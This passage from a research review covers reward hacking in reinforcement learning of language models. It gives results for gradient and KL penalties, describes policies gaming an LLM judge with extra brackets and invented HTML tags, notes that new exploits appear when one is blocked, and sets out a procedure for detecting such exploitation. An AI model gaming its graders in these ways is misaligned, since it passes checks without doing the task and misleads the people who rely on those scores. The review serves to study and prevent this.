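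Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 policies with Dr. GRPO, tuning the strength of each penalty. They trained the reward model on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences between answers to general requests, then used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. The LLM judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and scored solutions to grade-school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives percentage win rates for the reward model and percentage true accuracy for the other two rewards.

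| Reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Exact checks | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
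| Exact checks | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every row, with the largest gains when policies were trained against the LLM judge. Without a penalty, policies exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Even with the gradient penalty, training against the judge produced lower accuracy than training with exact checks, so the penalty did not fully make up for a weak judge. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the win rates for the reward model can't reveal errors in GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences.

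The size of the gradient could also warn of exploitation without an extra grader. In the unpenalised run with the LLM judge, it rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. However, the researchers warn that some exploits may lie in flat regions, where many variations of a bad answer all score well. The penalty could then encourage the exploit, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this, but padding seems a plausible case, since a judge that favours length may reward padding in almost any wording. Their mathematical argument also assumes that answers vary continuously, although text is discrete. They did not test a hybrid reward.

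### Fixing one flaw can expose another

When Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their training runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, the policy exploited a different pattern in all four. In three of those runs, the new pattern was one already identified in the exposure audit. Baldo and colleagues saw a similar result after retraining their reward model on known exploits.

Training the judge to reject many exploits at once can work better. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that false positives came to dominate five of ten GRPO runs on mathematics problems with an ordinary judge, but none of ten with a judge hardened in this way. A hardened judge still needs a new audit, because the policy may find exploits that the judge's training did not cover.

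### A procedure for a hybrid reward

No study has tested the following steps together. Most of the evidence comes from training with a single grader, so applying it to a hybrid reward is a judgement call.

1. Before training, sample several thousand answers from the starting policy and test both graders on any unusual patterns. The exposure audit by Lyu and colleagues supports this step for judges, though only with planted patterns. Auditing the classifier in the same way is a judgement.

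2. Repair the worst flaws and repeat the audit. The four runs with a blocked pattern support the second audit.

3. Choose two reference graders from model families that supply neither training grader, and add exact checks for any part of the task that allows them. The disagreement between Lee and colleagues' reference graders supports using more than one. Stopping at two is a judgement about cost.

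4. If the judge uses a long rubric, try removing 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, and compare a gradient penalty with a KL penalty in short runs. Yang and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues support each method separately, but nobody has tested them together.

5. Record each grader's raw score at every step, and run the reference graders about every 20 steps on a fixed set of prompts outside the training data. Yang and colleagues detected the decline at this interval, and the fastest CHERRL runs suggest that much longer gaps are risky.

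6. At several checkpoints, have people read at least 100 randomly chosen answers that both graders approved. In the Jev experiments, people found harmful responses that both Jev and GPT-4o mini had passed. The sample size and the number of checkpoints are judgements.

7. Stop if a reference score falls at two checks in a row while the training reward rises, then return to the checkpoint with the best reference score. The peaks that Yang and colleagues measured support going back. Waiting for a second fall is a judgement that trades speed for fewer false alarms.

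8. Search the saved answers for the shortcut and count it at widely spaced checkpoints, then at closer ones around the rise. RHDA dated planted flaws in this way. After repairing the flaw, restart from before the rise and return to step 1. Restarting that early is a judgement, based on the finding that policies exploit patterns sooner when they already write them often.

9. Test the final policy on new prompts, with people or graders that had no part in choosing the checkpoint, because the best of many noisy scores is probably too high. This follows from statistics, not from an experiment with hybrid rewards.
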